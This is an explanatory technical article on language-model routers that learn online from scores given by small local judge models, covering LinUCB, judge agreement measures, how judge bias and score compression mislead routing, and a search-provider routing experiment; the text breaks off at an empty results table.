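# Small Local Language Models as Judges for Online Routing, and How Well They Track Larger Judges

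## How a router learns from scores, and what a judge model does

A language model router chooses which of several models or services handles each request. Operators use routers because models often differ far more in price than in quality. In *ParetoBandit*, Taberner-Miller (2026) tested an open-source router on three models. A request cost about $0.015 on Gemini-2.5-Pro and about $0.0005 on Mistral-Large, yet their answers averaged 0.932 and 0.923 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Some routers learn from benchmark data which requests need the expensive model, and then stay fixed. Others keep learning from the traffic they serve, which requires a score for each answer. A small language model running on the operator's own hardware can supply these scores cheaply by grading answers as they come back.

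Suppose a user pastes in a rental contract and asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit. The router uses a small encoder model to turn the text into a list of numbers, called features. From these it computes a score for each model in the pool, and it sends the request to the model with the highest score. The answer goes to the user, and a copy of the question and answer goes to a small local model, the judge, with an instruction to grade the answer. The judge returns a number, such as 0.7. The router then updates its record of the model that answered, which changes the scores for the next similar request. ParetoBandit runs this update separately from serving the answer, so the user doesn't have to wait for the grading. It also stores the features, so it can still use a grade that arrives hours later.

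### Learning from the chosen answer only

The mathematical model for this loop is the contextual bandit. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them learns what each machine pays only by playing it. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied the idea to news stories on Yahoo's front page. In each round, the learner receives a description of the situation, picks one option, called an arm, and observes the payoff of that arm alone. In routing, the arms are the models or services. The payoff, or reward, is a numerical score, usually from 0 to 1, for the quality of the chosen arm's answer.

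Regret measures such a learner's performance as the total reward the best arm for each request would have earned, minus the total the router earned. If the best choices average a reward of 0.9 and the router averages 0.8, regret after 1,000 requests is 100. A live system cannot compute its own regret, since nobody knows what the other arms would have answered. Researchers compute it on benchmarks where every model has already answered every prompt.

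Keeping regret low takes a compromise. A router that always picks the arm with the best record may never find out that another arm is better, because a few unlucky early grades can end that arm's trials. A router that keeps trying everything wastes requests on poor arms. LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward. For a request with features x, arm a gets the score

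x·θₐ + α √(xᵀ Aₐ⁻¹ x)

and the router picks the arm with the highest score. The first term is the estimated reward. Here θₐ is a list of weights, one per feature, which the algorithm fits to arm a's past rewards by ridge regression (ordinary linear regression with a pull towards zero). The second term is the bonus. The matrix Aₐ accumulates the features of the requests that arm a has handled, so the bonus is large when the arm has handled few requests resembling x and shrinks as such requests build up. The constant α sets how strongly the router favours exploring. After a reward r comes in, the router adds x xᵀ to Aₐ and r·x to a running total bₐ, and recomputes θₐ as Aₐ⁻¹ bₐ. The records of the other arms stay as they were.

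A toy example shows how one grade can change the router's choice. Take α = 1 and a single feature that always equals 1, so that A is one plus the number of requests an arm has handled. Arm 1 has handled 99 requests and earned a total reward of 80, which gives an estimate of 0.80, a bonus of 0.10 and a score of 0.90. Arm 2 has handled 3 requests and earned 2, which gives an estimate of 0.50, a bonus of 0.50 and a score of 1.00. The router picks arm 2 despite its worse record. If the judge grades the new answer 0.2, arm 2's score drops to 0.89 and the next request goes to arm 1, but if the grade is 0.9, the score rises to 1.03 and the next request goes to arm 2 again. A single grade would barely change arm 1's score, because arm 1 already has 99 rewards.

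LinUCB assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, which some researchers think is too simple for routing. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave several algorithms the same features. LinUCB reached an average score of 0.617, compared with 0.743 for a small neural network trained by policy gradient, a method that adjusts choice probabilities directly. Wei and colleagues attribute the gap to the linear assumption, but a linear version of their policy-gradient router scored 0.740, so most of the gap seems to come from the training method. In *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, Tsai and Tran (2026) still add a bonus to the estimated reward, but they compute the estimate with a neural network.

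All of these methods learn only from the arm they chose. Scoring every arm on every request would remove the need to explore, but it would require an answer from every model, which, as Taberner-Miller points out, multiplies the cost by the number of models. It would also defeat the purpose of routing, since an operator who had all the answers could show the user the best one.

Developers sometimes run every model on a set of prompts once, before deployment. In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 5,000 prompts to get a complete table of rewards. Learning from one reward at a time is slow, and a router that starts with no data can do worse than sending every request to one model. When they revealed only one reward per prompt to such a router, which used the LinUCB algorithm, it scored 69.8 on RouterArena, a public benchmark that combines accuracy and cost. Sending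 every request to DeepSeek-chat scored 70.3. The version they submitted to the benchmark, which began with complete rewards on a separate set of prompts, scored 72.1.

### Where the reward comes from

On Yahoo's front page, clicks supplied the reward automatically. Li and colleagues recorded 1 if a reader clicked the story and 0 if not. A language model's answer produces no such signal, and live requests arrive without correct answers that the router could check the reply against. Users can rate answers, but few do so reliably. Taberner-Miller notes that ParetoBandit has not yet been tested with noisy, sparse human feedback, and expects live labels to arrive late and for only a fraction of requests. Bao and colleagues leave the source of the quality score open. In production it may be a validator that the operator writes (a program that checks whether code runs, for instance), user feedback,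 or a judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's answer). Of these, only the judge can cover nearly any kind of request and grade every answer.

The judge's score is often only part of what the router learns from. Bao and colleagues compute the reward as the quality score, minus 0.4 times the normalised price, minus 0.3 times the normalised delay, minus penalties for failures such as malformed output. With these default weights, a judge that overrates an answer by 0.2 cancels half of the largest possible price penalty.

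Scoring models entered this field through cascades. FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou introduced in 2023, queries models from cheap to expensive and stops once a scoring model accepts the answer. The scorer was DistilBERT, a small language model trained for that one task, and its score determined only whether the request went on to the next model. *PickLLM* (Sikeridis, Ramdass and Pareek, 2024) used scores as rewards for its router. The reward combined price and delay with a quality score from either a trained reward model or GPT-3.5-turbo prompted to act as a judge. PickLLM was a non-contextual bandit, since it ignored the content of individual requests, and it settled on one model for the rest of a session. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, list another router from 2024, MAR, that also learned from a judge. Their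 own system is a full contextual bandit with a local judge of one billion parameters.

That is near the bottom of the range for a small judge, which is one that fits on a single local GPU (in practice, up to about 14 billion parameters). The term "cheap judge" is broader and covers any judge that costs much less than the stronger one it stands in for, whether it runs locally or over the internet.

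### Turning a judgment into a number

A router usually has only one answer to judge and no answer key. Its judge must therefore be pointwise, scoring one answer alone, and reference-free, working without a correct answer for comparison. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that pairwise judging, which asks which of two answers is better, matches human evaluations more closely than scoring does. But it requires a second model call to generate the other answer.

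A small judge may lose little accuracy by scoring answers separately instead of comparing them in pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested judges on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. GPT-4o picked the preferred answer more often when it compared the two directly (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%). Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores (79.3%) than in its best pairwise result (76.8%).

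The simplest way to get a score from a judge is to ask for a number and read it from the output. *UQLM* (2025), a software package for estimating how far to trust a model's answers, offers four scales, with final scores between 0 and 1: incorrect or correct; incorrect, uncertain (0.5) or correct; five levels spaced 0.25 apart; and any value in the range. Gu and colleagues warn that models phrase the same verdict in different ways, so rules for extracting it break easily. Developers can restrict the model to a fixed output format, though this can distort its judgment.

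A weighted rubric splits quality into parts and weights each one. For the ParetoBandit experiments, Taberner-Miller had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, score each answer on reasoning (weight 0.4), instruction following (0.3) and communication (0.3). *Taming Variability* (2025) describes a Llama-3.1-8B judge for short factual answers that weights correctness at 0.60, faithfulness at 0.20, completeness at 0.15 and clarity at 0.05. An answer with worthless reasoning can still earn 0.6 under the first rubric if it follows instructions and reads perfectly, while a wrong and unfaithful answer can earn at most 0.2 under the second. But the second judge is reference-based, meaning its prompt includes paraphrases of the acceptable answers, which a router in live use does not have.

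The third method skips the written verdict. Before a language model writes its next token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The operator asks "Is this answer correct?" and computes

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where each P adds up the variants of the word, such as "Yes" and "YES". *Generative Verifiers* (2024) used the probability of "Yes" in this way to rank candidate solutions to problems, with a model trained for the purpose. The same formula works on an ordinary model without extra training. Its advantage is resolution. An answer that gets "yes" with probability 0.55 and one that gets it with probability 0.99 both yield a written "yes", and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes the bare verdict as a one-bit degradation of the underlying score, full of ties. The method needs access to the probabilities. A local model exposes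 all of them, while a commercial service may return only the top 20 or none, so here the small judge has an advantage over a stronger one behind an interface.

The same method improves scores on a scale. Suppose a judge puts 60% of its probability on a score of 4 and 40% on 5 for one answer, and 60% on 4 and 40% on 1 for another. The written score is 4 both times, but the averages are 4.4 and 2.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of inconsistent comparisons between answers. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a nine-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B's written scores tied on 35% of the RewardBench pairs and reached 72.2% accuracy, counting a tie as half right. Averaging over the score probabilities raised accuracy to 79.3%. When the judge explained itself first, the accuracy of the averaged scores fell to 72.7%, apparently because the model commits to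 one line of reasoning and then puts nearly all its probability on one score. Skipping the explanation also makes the judge faster, which is useful for a router.

A newer option is a model built to return such scores. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, tested three of these "decision models", which answer a yes/no question with a number from 0 to 1. Two of the three have a known base model, and both judged more accurately than that base model did when it got the same question, at 28% to 43% lower cost per score. (One of those base models has 27 billion parameters, too many for a small judge as defined above.)

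The experiment also shows that a judge's scores depend heavily on the question it is asked. One decision model, JEV, graded the individual steps of recorded attempts at household tasks in a text game. When asked whether a step had helped, it scored steps that achieved a subgoal 0.36 higher than steps that changed nothing. When asked whether the task would succeed, it scored them only 0.05 higher on the same recordings.

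### Measuring agreement between judges

To find out whether a small judge's numbers deserve trust, researchers usually compare them with those of a reference judge, a larger or stronger model whose scores serve as the standard. The most direct measure is percent agreement, the share of answers on which both judges give the same verdict. It can mislead badly when most answers are good. Suppose two judges each grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

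| | Reference judge: pass | Reference judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge: pass | 90 | 5 |
| Small judge: fail | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the answers. Yet the small judge passed all five answers that the reference judge failed, and failed five that the reference judge passed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

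A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each judge passes 95% of answers, so two judges passing answers at random at that rate would agree 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time. The observed agreement is 90.0%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. If one judge passed everything, agreement would rise to 95%, but kappa would be exactly zero. A router couldn't learn which arm is better from that judge, because every arm would earn the same reward.

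For scores on a scale, many studies report Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the rankings from two judges' scores match. It ranges from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). For n answers with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks.

Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure the gaps between them. If a reference judge scores four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and a small judge scores them 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92, the correlation is 1. But the gap between the best and worst answers is 0.8 for the reference judge and only 0.03 for the small judge. Under Bao and colleagues' default weights, a price difference of 8% of the cost scale would outweigh a gap of 0.03, so the router would send its traffic to the model with the worst answers if it were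 that much cheaper.

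## Theory: how a judge's errors affect what the router learns

A router that learns from a judge observes only the judge's scores, not the quality of the answers. Suppose the judge's scores on one kind of request average 0.75 for one arm and 0.72 for another. As scores come in, the router's estimates approach these averages, its uncertainty bonuses shrink, and it sends nearly all such requests to the first arm, whether or not that arm's answers are better. A proof that a bandit algorithm has low regret therefore covers only regret in judge scores. It shows that the router loses little judge score compared with always choosing the arm with the highest expected judge score, but that arm may not give the best answers.

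Whether the two are the same arm depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. A simple model splits each score into five parts:

score = offset + slope × quality + prompt effect + arm bias + noise

The offset is a constant that a lenient judge adds to every score. The slope is how much the score rises when true quality rises by one unit. The prompt effect is what the judge adds or subtracts on a particular prompt, whichever arm answered it. For example, a judge may give low scores to all answers about tax law. The arm bias is what the judge adds on average to one arm's answers regardless of their quality, perhaps because that model writes long, well-formatted text. Noise is the remainder, which varies at random from answer to answer.

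Averaging over many similar requests and subtracting one arm's result from the other's leaves

expected score gap = slope × quality gap + difference in arm bias

A judge that scores every answer 0.2 too high does no harm, because the offset cancels when the router compares arms. If the offset changed during use, it would bias the comparison. For example, if the operator switched to a judge that scores 0.1 higher, an arm tried mostly after the switch would look better than one tried mostly before it.

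### Errors that average out

Suppose two arms have true qualities of 0.80 and 0.70, and the judge has a slope of 1, no arm bias, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. After n scores per arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.25 × √(2/n). The gap of 0.10 equals two standard errors when n = 8 × 0.25² / 0.10² = 50. With 50 scores per arm, the worse arm still has the higher average about 2% of the time.

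Noise delays learning, but the total loss is modest. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, give the long-run minimum for any consistently good algorithm when rewards follow a normal distribution. Over T requests, such an algorithm sends about

2 ln T / ln(1 + gap² / noise variance)

of them to the weaker arm. In the example this comes to about 124 of the first 10,000 requests. Each costs 0.10 in quality, so regret is about 12. A router that settled on the weaker arm from the start would have a regret of 1,000.

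A judge that returns only pass or fail is noisier than one that returns graded scores. If the arms pass 80% and 70% of the time, separating them by two standard errors takes about 148 verdicts per arm instead of 50. In *No One Size Fits All* (2026), a bandit chose how to rewrite a user's query so that a language model would make fewer false statements. When the reward was the judge's verdict alone, nearly all rewards fell on two values, and exploration suffered. The full reward also included two measures of textual similarity, but one of them, BLEU, counts word overlap with a reference text, which a live router usually lacks.

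A prompt effect is the same for every arm, so it doesn't change their order. It still adds variance, because the router tries each prompt on only one arm, and one arm may get easier prompts by chance. If the prompt effect has a standard deviation of 0.20, the total variance rises from 0.0625 to 0.1025, and the number of scores needed per arm rises from 50 to 82. If both arms answered every prompt, the effect would cancel within each pair and 50 would be enough. The arms also need to receive comparable prompts. If traffic gets harder in a way the router's features don't capture, an arm tried mostly in the hard period will look worse than it is.

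Ji and colleagues show how to remove some of this variance with an easily obtained side measurement. In one test, their bandit chose among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of over 12,000 exam and textbook questions. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered the same questions, and its accuracy was used to measure their difficulty. Suppose one arm answers 80% of its questions correctly, and Llama answers 70% of those same questions correctly but only 60% of a large pool. The arm has drawn easy questions, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of the arm's accuracy, for instance to 75%. It calculates the size of the correction from the data.

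A constant error in the gauge cancels because it appears in both of Llama's averages. With a large enough pool, the variance of each arm's estimate falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the gauge and the arm's reward. In this test ρ² averaged 0.146, and Ji and colleagues report that regret fell in proportion. A contextual router's features can also remove some of this variance if they predict which prompts the judge scores harshly. Neither method can correct an arm bias, because both only make the estimate of the arm's average score more precise.

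### Compressed scores

A slope below 1 shrinks the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. Researchers have measured this compression in real judges. At a slope of 0.4, the quality gap of 0.10 becomes a score gap of 0.04. If the noise stays at 0.25, separating the arms takes 8 × 0.25² / 0.04², or about 313 scores per arm. The weaker arm then receives about 729 of the first 10,000 requests instead of 124, by the formula for the long-run minimum.

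Compression does more damage when the reward includes a price. Suppose the better arm has a true advantage of 0.10 but is more expensive and carries a cost penalty of 0.06. Its net advantage is 0.10 − 0.06 = +0.04, so the router should choose it. A judge with slope 0.4 shrinks the 0.10 advantage to 0.04, and subtracting the penalty leaves −0.02. The router therefore settles on the cheaper arm, however long it runs, and its regret grows by 40 with every further 1,000 requests. The table gives the same calculation for other slopes, with the numbers of scores rounded up.

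| Slope | Gap in judge scores | Scores per arm for two standard errors | Net gap after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 50 | +0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 79 | +0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 139 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 313 | −0.02 |

The third column assumes that the noise stays the same as the slope falls. If the noise shrank in proportion to the slope, as the gap does, 50 scores per arm would still be enough. Even then, LinUCB would explore for longer if the operator left α unchanged, because its bonus does not depend on the scores. In the earlier toy example, an arm's bonus was 0.10 after 99 requests and would fall to 0.04 after about 625.

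The last column doesn't depend on the noise. An operator who knew that the slope was 0.4 could multiply the penalty by 0.4 as well. The penalty would then be 0.024, the net gap would be +0.016, and the router would choose the right arm. But the operator would need some answers of known quality to find the slope.

### Arm bias

Arm bias does not average out, because it shifts the arm's mean score. In the example without a price, the router picks the wrong arm if the judge's bias towards the weaker arm exceeds 0.10 at slope 1, or 0.04 at slope 0.4.

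A router also cannot detect the bias from its scores. Suppose the scores average 0.80 for arm 1 and 0.70 for arm 2. Arm 1 is better if the judge is unbiased, but arm 2 is better if the judge overrates arm 1 by 0.15 and arm 1's true quality is 0.65. The scores look identical in both cases, so any method that uses only scores will choose arm 1 equally often in both. If it chooses arm 1 more than half the time, it is usually wrong in the second case; otherwise, it is wrong at least half the time in the first. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when bias may differ by arm, every method that relies on judge scores alone has some situation in which it picks the wrong arm with probability at least one half, however many scores it collects. The paper adds that collecting more scores can increase confidence in the wrong choice.

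*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a pairwise judge's bias cannot be estimated statistically, for example by adding a term for elaborate answers to the model and subtracting its effect. The paper's model gives each answer an unknown quality, plus a bonus if the answer is elaborate. Raising the assumed quality of every elaborate answer by 0.3 and lowering the assumed bonus by 0.3 leaves every predicted outcome unchanged, so every size of bonus fits the data equally well. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, and using 26 times as many comparisons did not help. An analyst who reports a "debiased" score has in effect assumed that quality and elaborateness are unrelated.

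The same problem arises in routing when each model has a fixed style. Quality and arm bias enter the expected score only as a sum, so extra scores cannot separate them. Separating them takes outside information. Xu and colleagues could estimate the bonus once they presented the same content in both a terse and an elaborate form, because the quality then stayed fixed while the style changed. (They found the bias strong in several cheap judges and absent in frontier models.)

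The other source of outside information is a set of trusted grades. Ao and colleagues write an arm's true average as its average judge score plus the average difference between the true grade and the judge's score. The router can compute the first term from the judge's scores alone, but the second requires human audits. If the operator audits mainly answers with suspicious scores, a plain average of the audited grades can stay wrong no matter how many answers are audited, so Ao and colleagues weight each audited case by one over its probability of selection.

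### Predicted scores for untried arms

A router learns slowly largely because it receives only one arm's reward per request. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) proposes filling in some of the missing rewards with predictions, called surrogate rewards. Language models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's result helps predict the others'.

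In their method, CABS, the developer trains a small network before deployment on logged questions that every model has answered. Given a new question and the score of the model that answered it, the network predicts how much better or worse the other models would have done. In live use, the router picks a model and observes its real reward, and the network supplies surrogate rewards for some of the models the router didn't pick. The router subtracts a running estimate of each model's surrogate bias before learning from these surrogates. Predicting them takes about 0.22 milliseconds, on top of the roughly 12 milliseconds needed to encode the question, which a contextual router has to do anyway.

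CABS comes in two versions. The coupled version pools real and surrogate rewards and fits one model to both. The decoupled version runs two learners side by side, one that uses real rewards only and one that also uses surrogates, and shifts weight towards whichever has been losing less. For K arms, d features, T requests and m surrogates per request, the upper bounds on regret are, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

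- real rewards only: √(dKT)
- coupled: √(dKT/(m+1)) + ε√(K²T/(m+1))
- decoupled: the smaller of the two

Here ε is the largest random error a surrogate can have. With ten arms and four accurate surrogates per request, the main term is the same as for a router with two arms. The decoupled version keeps the ordinary guarantee even if the surrogates are useless.

Sridhar and colleagues tested CABS on three benchmarks with complete tables of rewards, with reward defined as accuracy minus a weighted price. The table shows the average rewards of the linear version of decoupled CABS at the lowest price weights. The last column instead shows those of an idealised learner that sees every arm's true reward after each request.

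| Benchmark | LinUCB | CABS, decoupled | LinUCB with all rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 0.488 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| RouterBench | 0.628 | 0.675 | 0.684 |
| SPROUT | 0.758 | 0.772 | 0.796 |

Decoupled CABS beat LinUCB by 0.007 to 0.048 in every combination of the three benchmarks and three ranges of price weights. Its lead over the strongest competing bandit in each setting was smaller, averaging 7.0% on Open LLM Leaderboard v2, 2.3% on RouterBench and 0.8% on SPROUT.

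The gains depended on using surrogates selectively. By default, CABS keeps only surrogates that predict an unusually large difference from the chosen arm. When the researchers used surrogates for every untried arm on RouterBench, the average reward at low price weights fell from 0.675 to 0.643. Linear Thompson sampling, a standard bandit that uses no surrogates and explores by random draws instead of a bonus, scored higher, at 0.651.

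To test robustness, Sridhar and colleagues corrupted the surrogates on RouterBench. They lowered the predicted rewards of the better half of the arms and raised those of the worse half, by up to 0.20. They also added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.50. At low price weights, the worst corruption raised decoupled CABS's average regret per request from 0.214 to 0.246, still below LinUCB's 0.261. The coupled version's regret rose from 0.254 to 0.276. At higher price weights, the coupled version did worse than LinUCB even with uncorrupted surrogates.

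That last result is hard to predict from the theory. In the coupled bound, noise outweighs the main term only when ε exceeds √(d/K). With the 128 features and 11 models of the RouterBench test, that threshold is about 3.4, but errors on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. One likely reason is that the bound assumes a fixed bias for each arm plus random noise, while the real errors depended partly on the question. A simple regression on the question's features predicted those errors with 5% to 13% lower squared error than a constant for each arm did.

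These tests corrupted only the surrogates and left the observed reward of the chosen arm intact. If that reward comes from a biased judge, both learners inside decoupled CABS receive the bias, and shifting weight between them can't remove it. The surrogates also contain the bias, because the network adds its predicted difference to the observed score. The "true" rewards in two of the three benchmarks are judge scores, from GPT-4 in RouterBench and from Llama 3.1 70B in SPROUT. Only Open LLM Leaderboard v2, where CABS had its largest lead, checks answers by exact match.

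### Choosing a reward when the outcome comes late

Sometimes a trustworthy measure of quality arrives too late to guide learning. For example, a support team may find out only after two weeks whether a customer's problem came back. The judge's score is then a fast stand-in for the slow outcome, and the operator can use old logs to check how good a stand-in it is. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of stand-in for a large online marketplace whose bandit picks a push notification for each user. The outcome that matters there, such as a purchase or booking, takes weeks to observe. Their work does not involve language model judges, but the statistical problem is the same.

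The obvious check, correlating the fast reward with the slow outcome over individual cases, can fail to distinguish a useful reward from a harmful one. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, this correlation was +0.77, but the reward included a bias that was largest for the worst arm. The arms' average rewards had exactly the reverse order of their average outcomes (a rank correlation of −1.0), and a policy that maximised the reward did 50% worse than choosing at random. In a matched simulation where the bias favoured the best arm, the correlation over cases was almost the same (+0.80), but the policy found the best arm.

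They therefore recommend comparing the order of the arms' averages, using a log in which cases were assigned to arms at random. This check can miss a harmful reward, as their test on a public dataset of forest types shows. The arms were seven types of forest, and the reward was a classifier's confidence. The researchers made the reward steadily worse by training the classifier to favour rare types. At one stage, the policy that followed the reward was 27% less accurate than the best fixed choice, yet the rank correlation across arms was still positive, at 0.21. This can happen because a rank correlation summarises the whole order, while one overrated arm can be enough to make a policy fail. The check is also weak when there are few arms, since a meaningless reward would put three arms in exactly the reverse order one time in six.

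A reward must also arrive often enough to learn from. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards that pointed to the same best choices, one available for every case and the other for only 10% of cases. An estimate from the complete log showed no difference between them. They also replayed the log in order, giving the learner the recorded reward when its choice matched the logged arm and skipping the entry otherwise. Early in the replay, the policy trained on the frequent reward led by 50 percentage points. This favours a judge that grades every answer over occasional user ratings, provided the judge ranks the arms correctly.

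Estimates from logs need care, because with K arms a fixed policy matches only about one entry in K. On real click data from a fashion retailer, a method that used a model to predict the missing outcomes gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474 for a policy's value, which excluded the true value of 0.00420. Methods that reweighted the matching entries gave intervals about 20 times wider, but these contained the true value.

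Delayed feedback adds a waiting period that extra traffic cannot shorten. In simulations with delays of 7 and 14 days, the bandit learned nothing until the delay had passed, and with the 14-day delay it had not converged after 60 days. Late audits are less of a problem if they only correct a judge. For the audit method of Ao and colleagues, the delay did not change the cost and postponed the final decision by at most the longest wait for an audit.

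On the marketplace's own data, the reward in use was a same-day signal that correlated with conversions user by user but ranked the five messages almost backwards, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. When the signal was measured over a longer window, the correlation became positive. With only five messages the estimate was very uncertain, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a warning rather than proof. The marketplace later ran a new test with the reward that had done best in their checks, and the overall business result did not improve. They attribute this to the messages performing almost alike among the users who produced most of the conversions. They did not compare the new reward with the old one in a randomised test.

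## A routing experiment with a one-billion-parameter judge

LQM-ContextRoute (Chu et al., May 2026) is a contextual bandit that uses Llama-3.2-1B as its online judge. Its arms are tool providers instead of language models. Once an AI agent has decided to search the web, the router chooses only whether to send the query to Tavily, Brave or DuckDuckGo. All three return a ranked list of text snippets, but they differ in speed, reliability and how useful the snippets are.

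Operators often handle this choice with a priority list, which sends every request to the first provider until it fails and then moves to the next. This works only if the list is in the right order. In a simulation with ten providers, a priority router reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) of 0.610 with a hand-tuned order and 0.005 with a mismatched one. The list cannot correct itself, because a provider that promptly returns useless snippets never counts as failing. A router that learns from graded responses could detect such a provider.

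### How the router scores a provider

For each query, the router uses three numbers per provider. Two of these come from LinUCB: an estimate of the provider's quality on the query and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The third is a running average of the provider's recent delays, which doesn't depend on the query because load affects the whole service. After the call, the router records the delay immediately and receives the judge's grade of the response later. Grading takes 64 milliseconds on average. Old grades drop out of a sliding window, so the estimates can adjust when a provider gets better or worse.

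Leaving exploration aside, the router picks the provider with the highest value of

score = u / (1 + τ/L)

where u is the estimated quality, τ the average delay and L a delay budget that the operator sets. In the experiments L was 1.5 seconds. A provider with quality 0.8 that takes 1.5 seconds scores 0.4, as does an instant provider with quality 0.4. A provider with zero quality scores zero however fast it is.

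Chu and colleagues derive the formula from a theorem about repeated cycles. If every call earns u and takes 1 + τ/L units of time, the long-run reward per unit of time is u / (1 + τ/L). The 1 reflects an assumption that each call takes a fixed time L in addition to the delay τ. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that the general properties they want from a score would also allow the denominator to be raised to any positive power. Squaring it, for example, would penalize slow providers much more.

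The router uses LinUCB's exploration bonus but divides it by 1 plus the gap between the provider's estimated quality and the best provider's. A provider that trails by 0.5 keeps two thirds of its bonus. This reduces calls to providers that look clearly worse, but Chu and colleagues warn that it can suppress exploration after an early error in the quality estimate, and their regret guarantee does not cover this change. A few bad early grades from a judge could cause such an error.

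### Dividing by delay instead of subtracting it

Many earlier routers subtract a delay penalty from the quality score. In the version that Chu and colleagues criticise, the reward is α times quality minus (1 − α) times relative delay, which is the delay divided by L, capped at 1. Their example uses α = 0.4 and compares a fast provider with nearly worthless answers to a slow one with decent answers. The table also includes Bao and colleagues' default weights for OrcaRouter, 1.0 for quality and 0.3 for delay.

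| | Fast, poor provider | Slow, good provider |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Relative delay | 0 | 1 |
| Additive reward, α = 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Additive reward, OrcaRouter's weights | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Ratio score | 0.10 | 0.325 |

With α = 0.4, the original additive reward favours the poor provider, while the ratio score favours the good one. But OrcaRouter's weights also favour the good one, as does the additive reward for any α above about 0.65. The failure comes from giving delay more weight than quality. Chu and colleagues prove that for every α below 1, some pair of providers exists for which the additive reward picks the worse one and the ratio score the better one. At α = 0.9, however, such pairs hardly matter, because if the faster provider is instant, its quality must be below about 0.11 and the better provider's below about 0.22.

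The ratio score also changes which of the judge's errors do harm. The paper does not analyse this, and the following calculations are not from it. Suppose the judge halves every score, so that the two providers in the table get 0.05 and 0.325. Their ratio scores become 0.05 and 0.16, and the good provider still wins. Multiplying every judge score by the same positive factor never changes the ranking, because it multiplies both ratio scores equally. With an additive reward, it can change the winner, as the earlier example with a price penalty showed.

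Now suppose the judge bunches its scores near the top of the scale, giving the poor provider 0.70 and the good one 0.80. The ranking is still correct, but the ratio scores are 0.70 and 0.80 / 2 = 0.40, so the router picks the poor provider. A provider with a relative delay of 1 must score more than twice as much as an instant one to be chosen. Since scores stop at 1, this is impossible when the instant provider scores above 0.5. With a lenient judge that rarely grades below 0.5, the router would almost always choose the faster of the two.

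A constant offset in the judge's grades can also change which provider wins here, though it would cancel if the router compared plain averages. With true qualities of 0.30 and 0.65, the ratio scores are 0.30 and 0.325, and the slow provider wins narrowly. If the judge adds 0.2 to both grades, the scores become 0.50 and 0.425, and the slow provider loses. An operator could fix this by subtracting the offset before dividing. In the bunched example, subtracting 0.68 from both grades leaves 0.02 and 0.12, and the good provider wins again by 0.06 to 0.02. But the operator would need some answers of known quality to find the offset.

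The ratio can also conflict with the paper's stated goal of maximizing average quality while keeping average delay within L. If 0.70 and 0.80 were the true qualities, sending every request to the slower provider would meet that goal, because its delay equals L, but the ratio would still favor the faster provider.

### Results on six groups of providers

Chu and colleagues tested the router on six pools of interchangeable providers. In the main pool, the three search services each searched for 200 factual questions from the HotpotQA and TriviaQA datasets. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, wrote an answer from each provider's snippets, and each answer received an F1 score. The resulting table had a score for every provider on every question, so every router could replay the same questions.

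The researchers simulated the delays, using profiles based on vendors' figures and live measurements. The delays changed during a run according to one of four load patterns. In the step pattern, the preferred provider became overloaded halfway through and recovered later. In the rotation pattern, the overload moved from one provider to the next, and in the spike pattern it came in random bursts. In the gradual pattern, delays rose and fell smoothly. Unless noted otherwise, each run lasted 200 rounds and was repeated with 50 random seeds.

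The two main competitors were SW-UCB, a bandit that ignores the query and learns from a sliding window of recent rewards, and ContextRoute, a contextual router with an additive reward. The last two columns of the table give LQM-ContextRoute's lead over each in percentage points. The retrieval pools use NDCG, which measures how close to the top of the results the relevant documents appear.

| Pool | Quality | Mean delay | Lead over SW-UCB | Lead over ContextRoute |
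|---|---|---|---|---|
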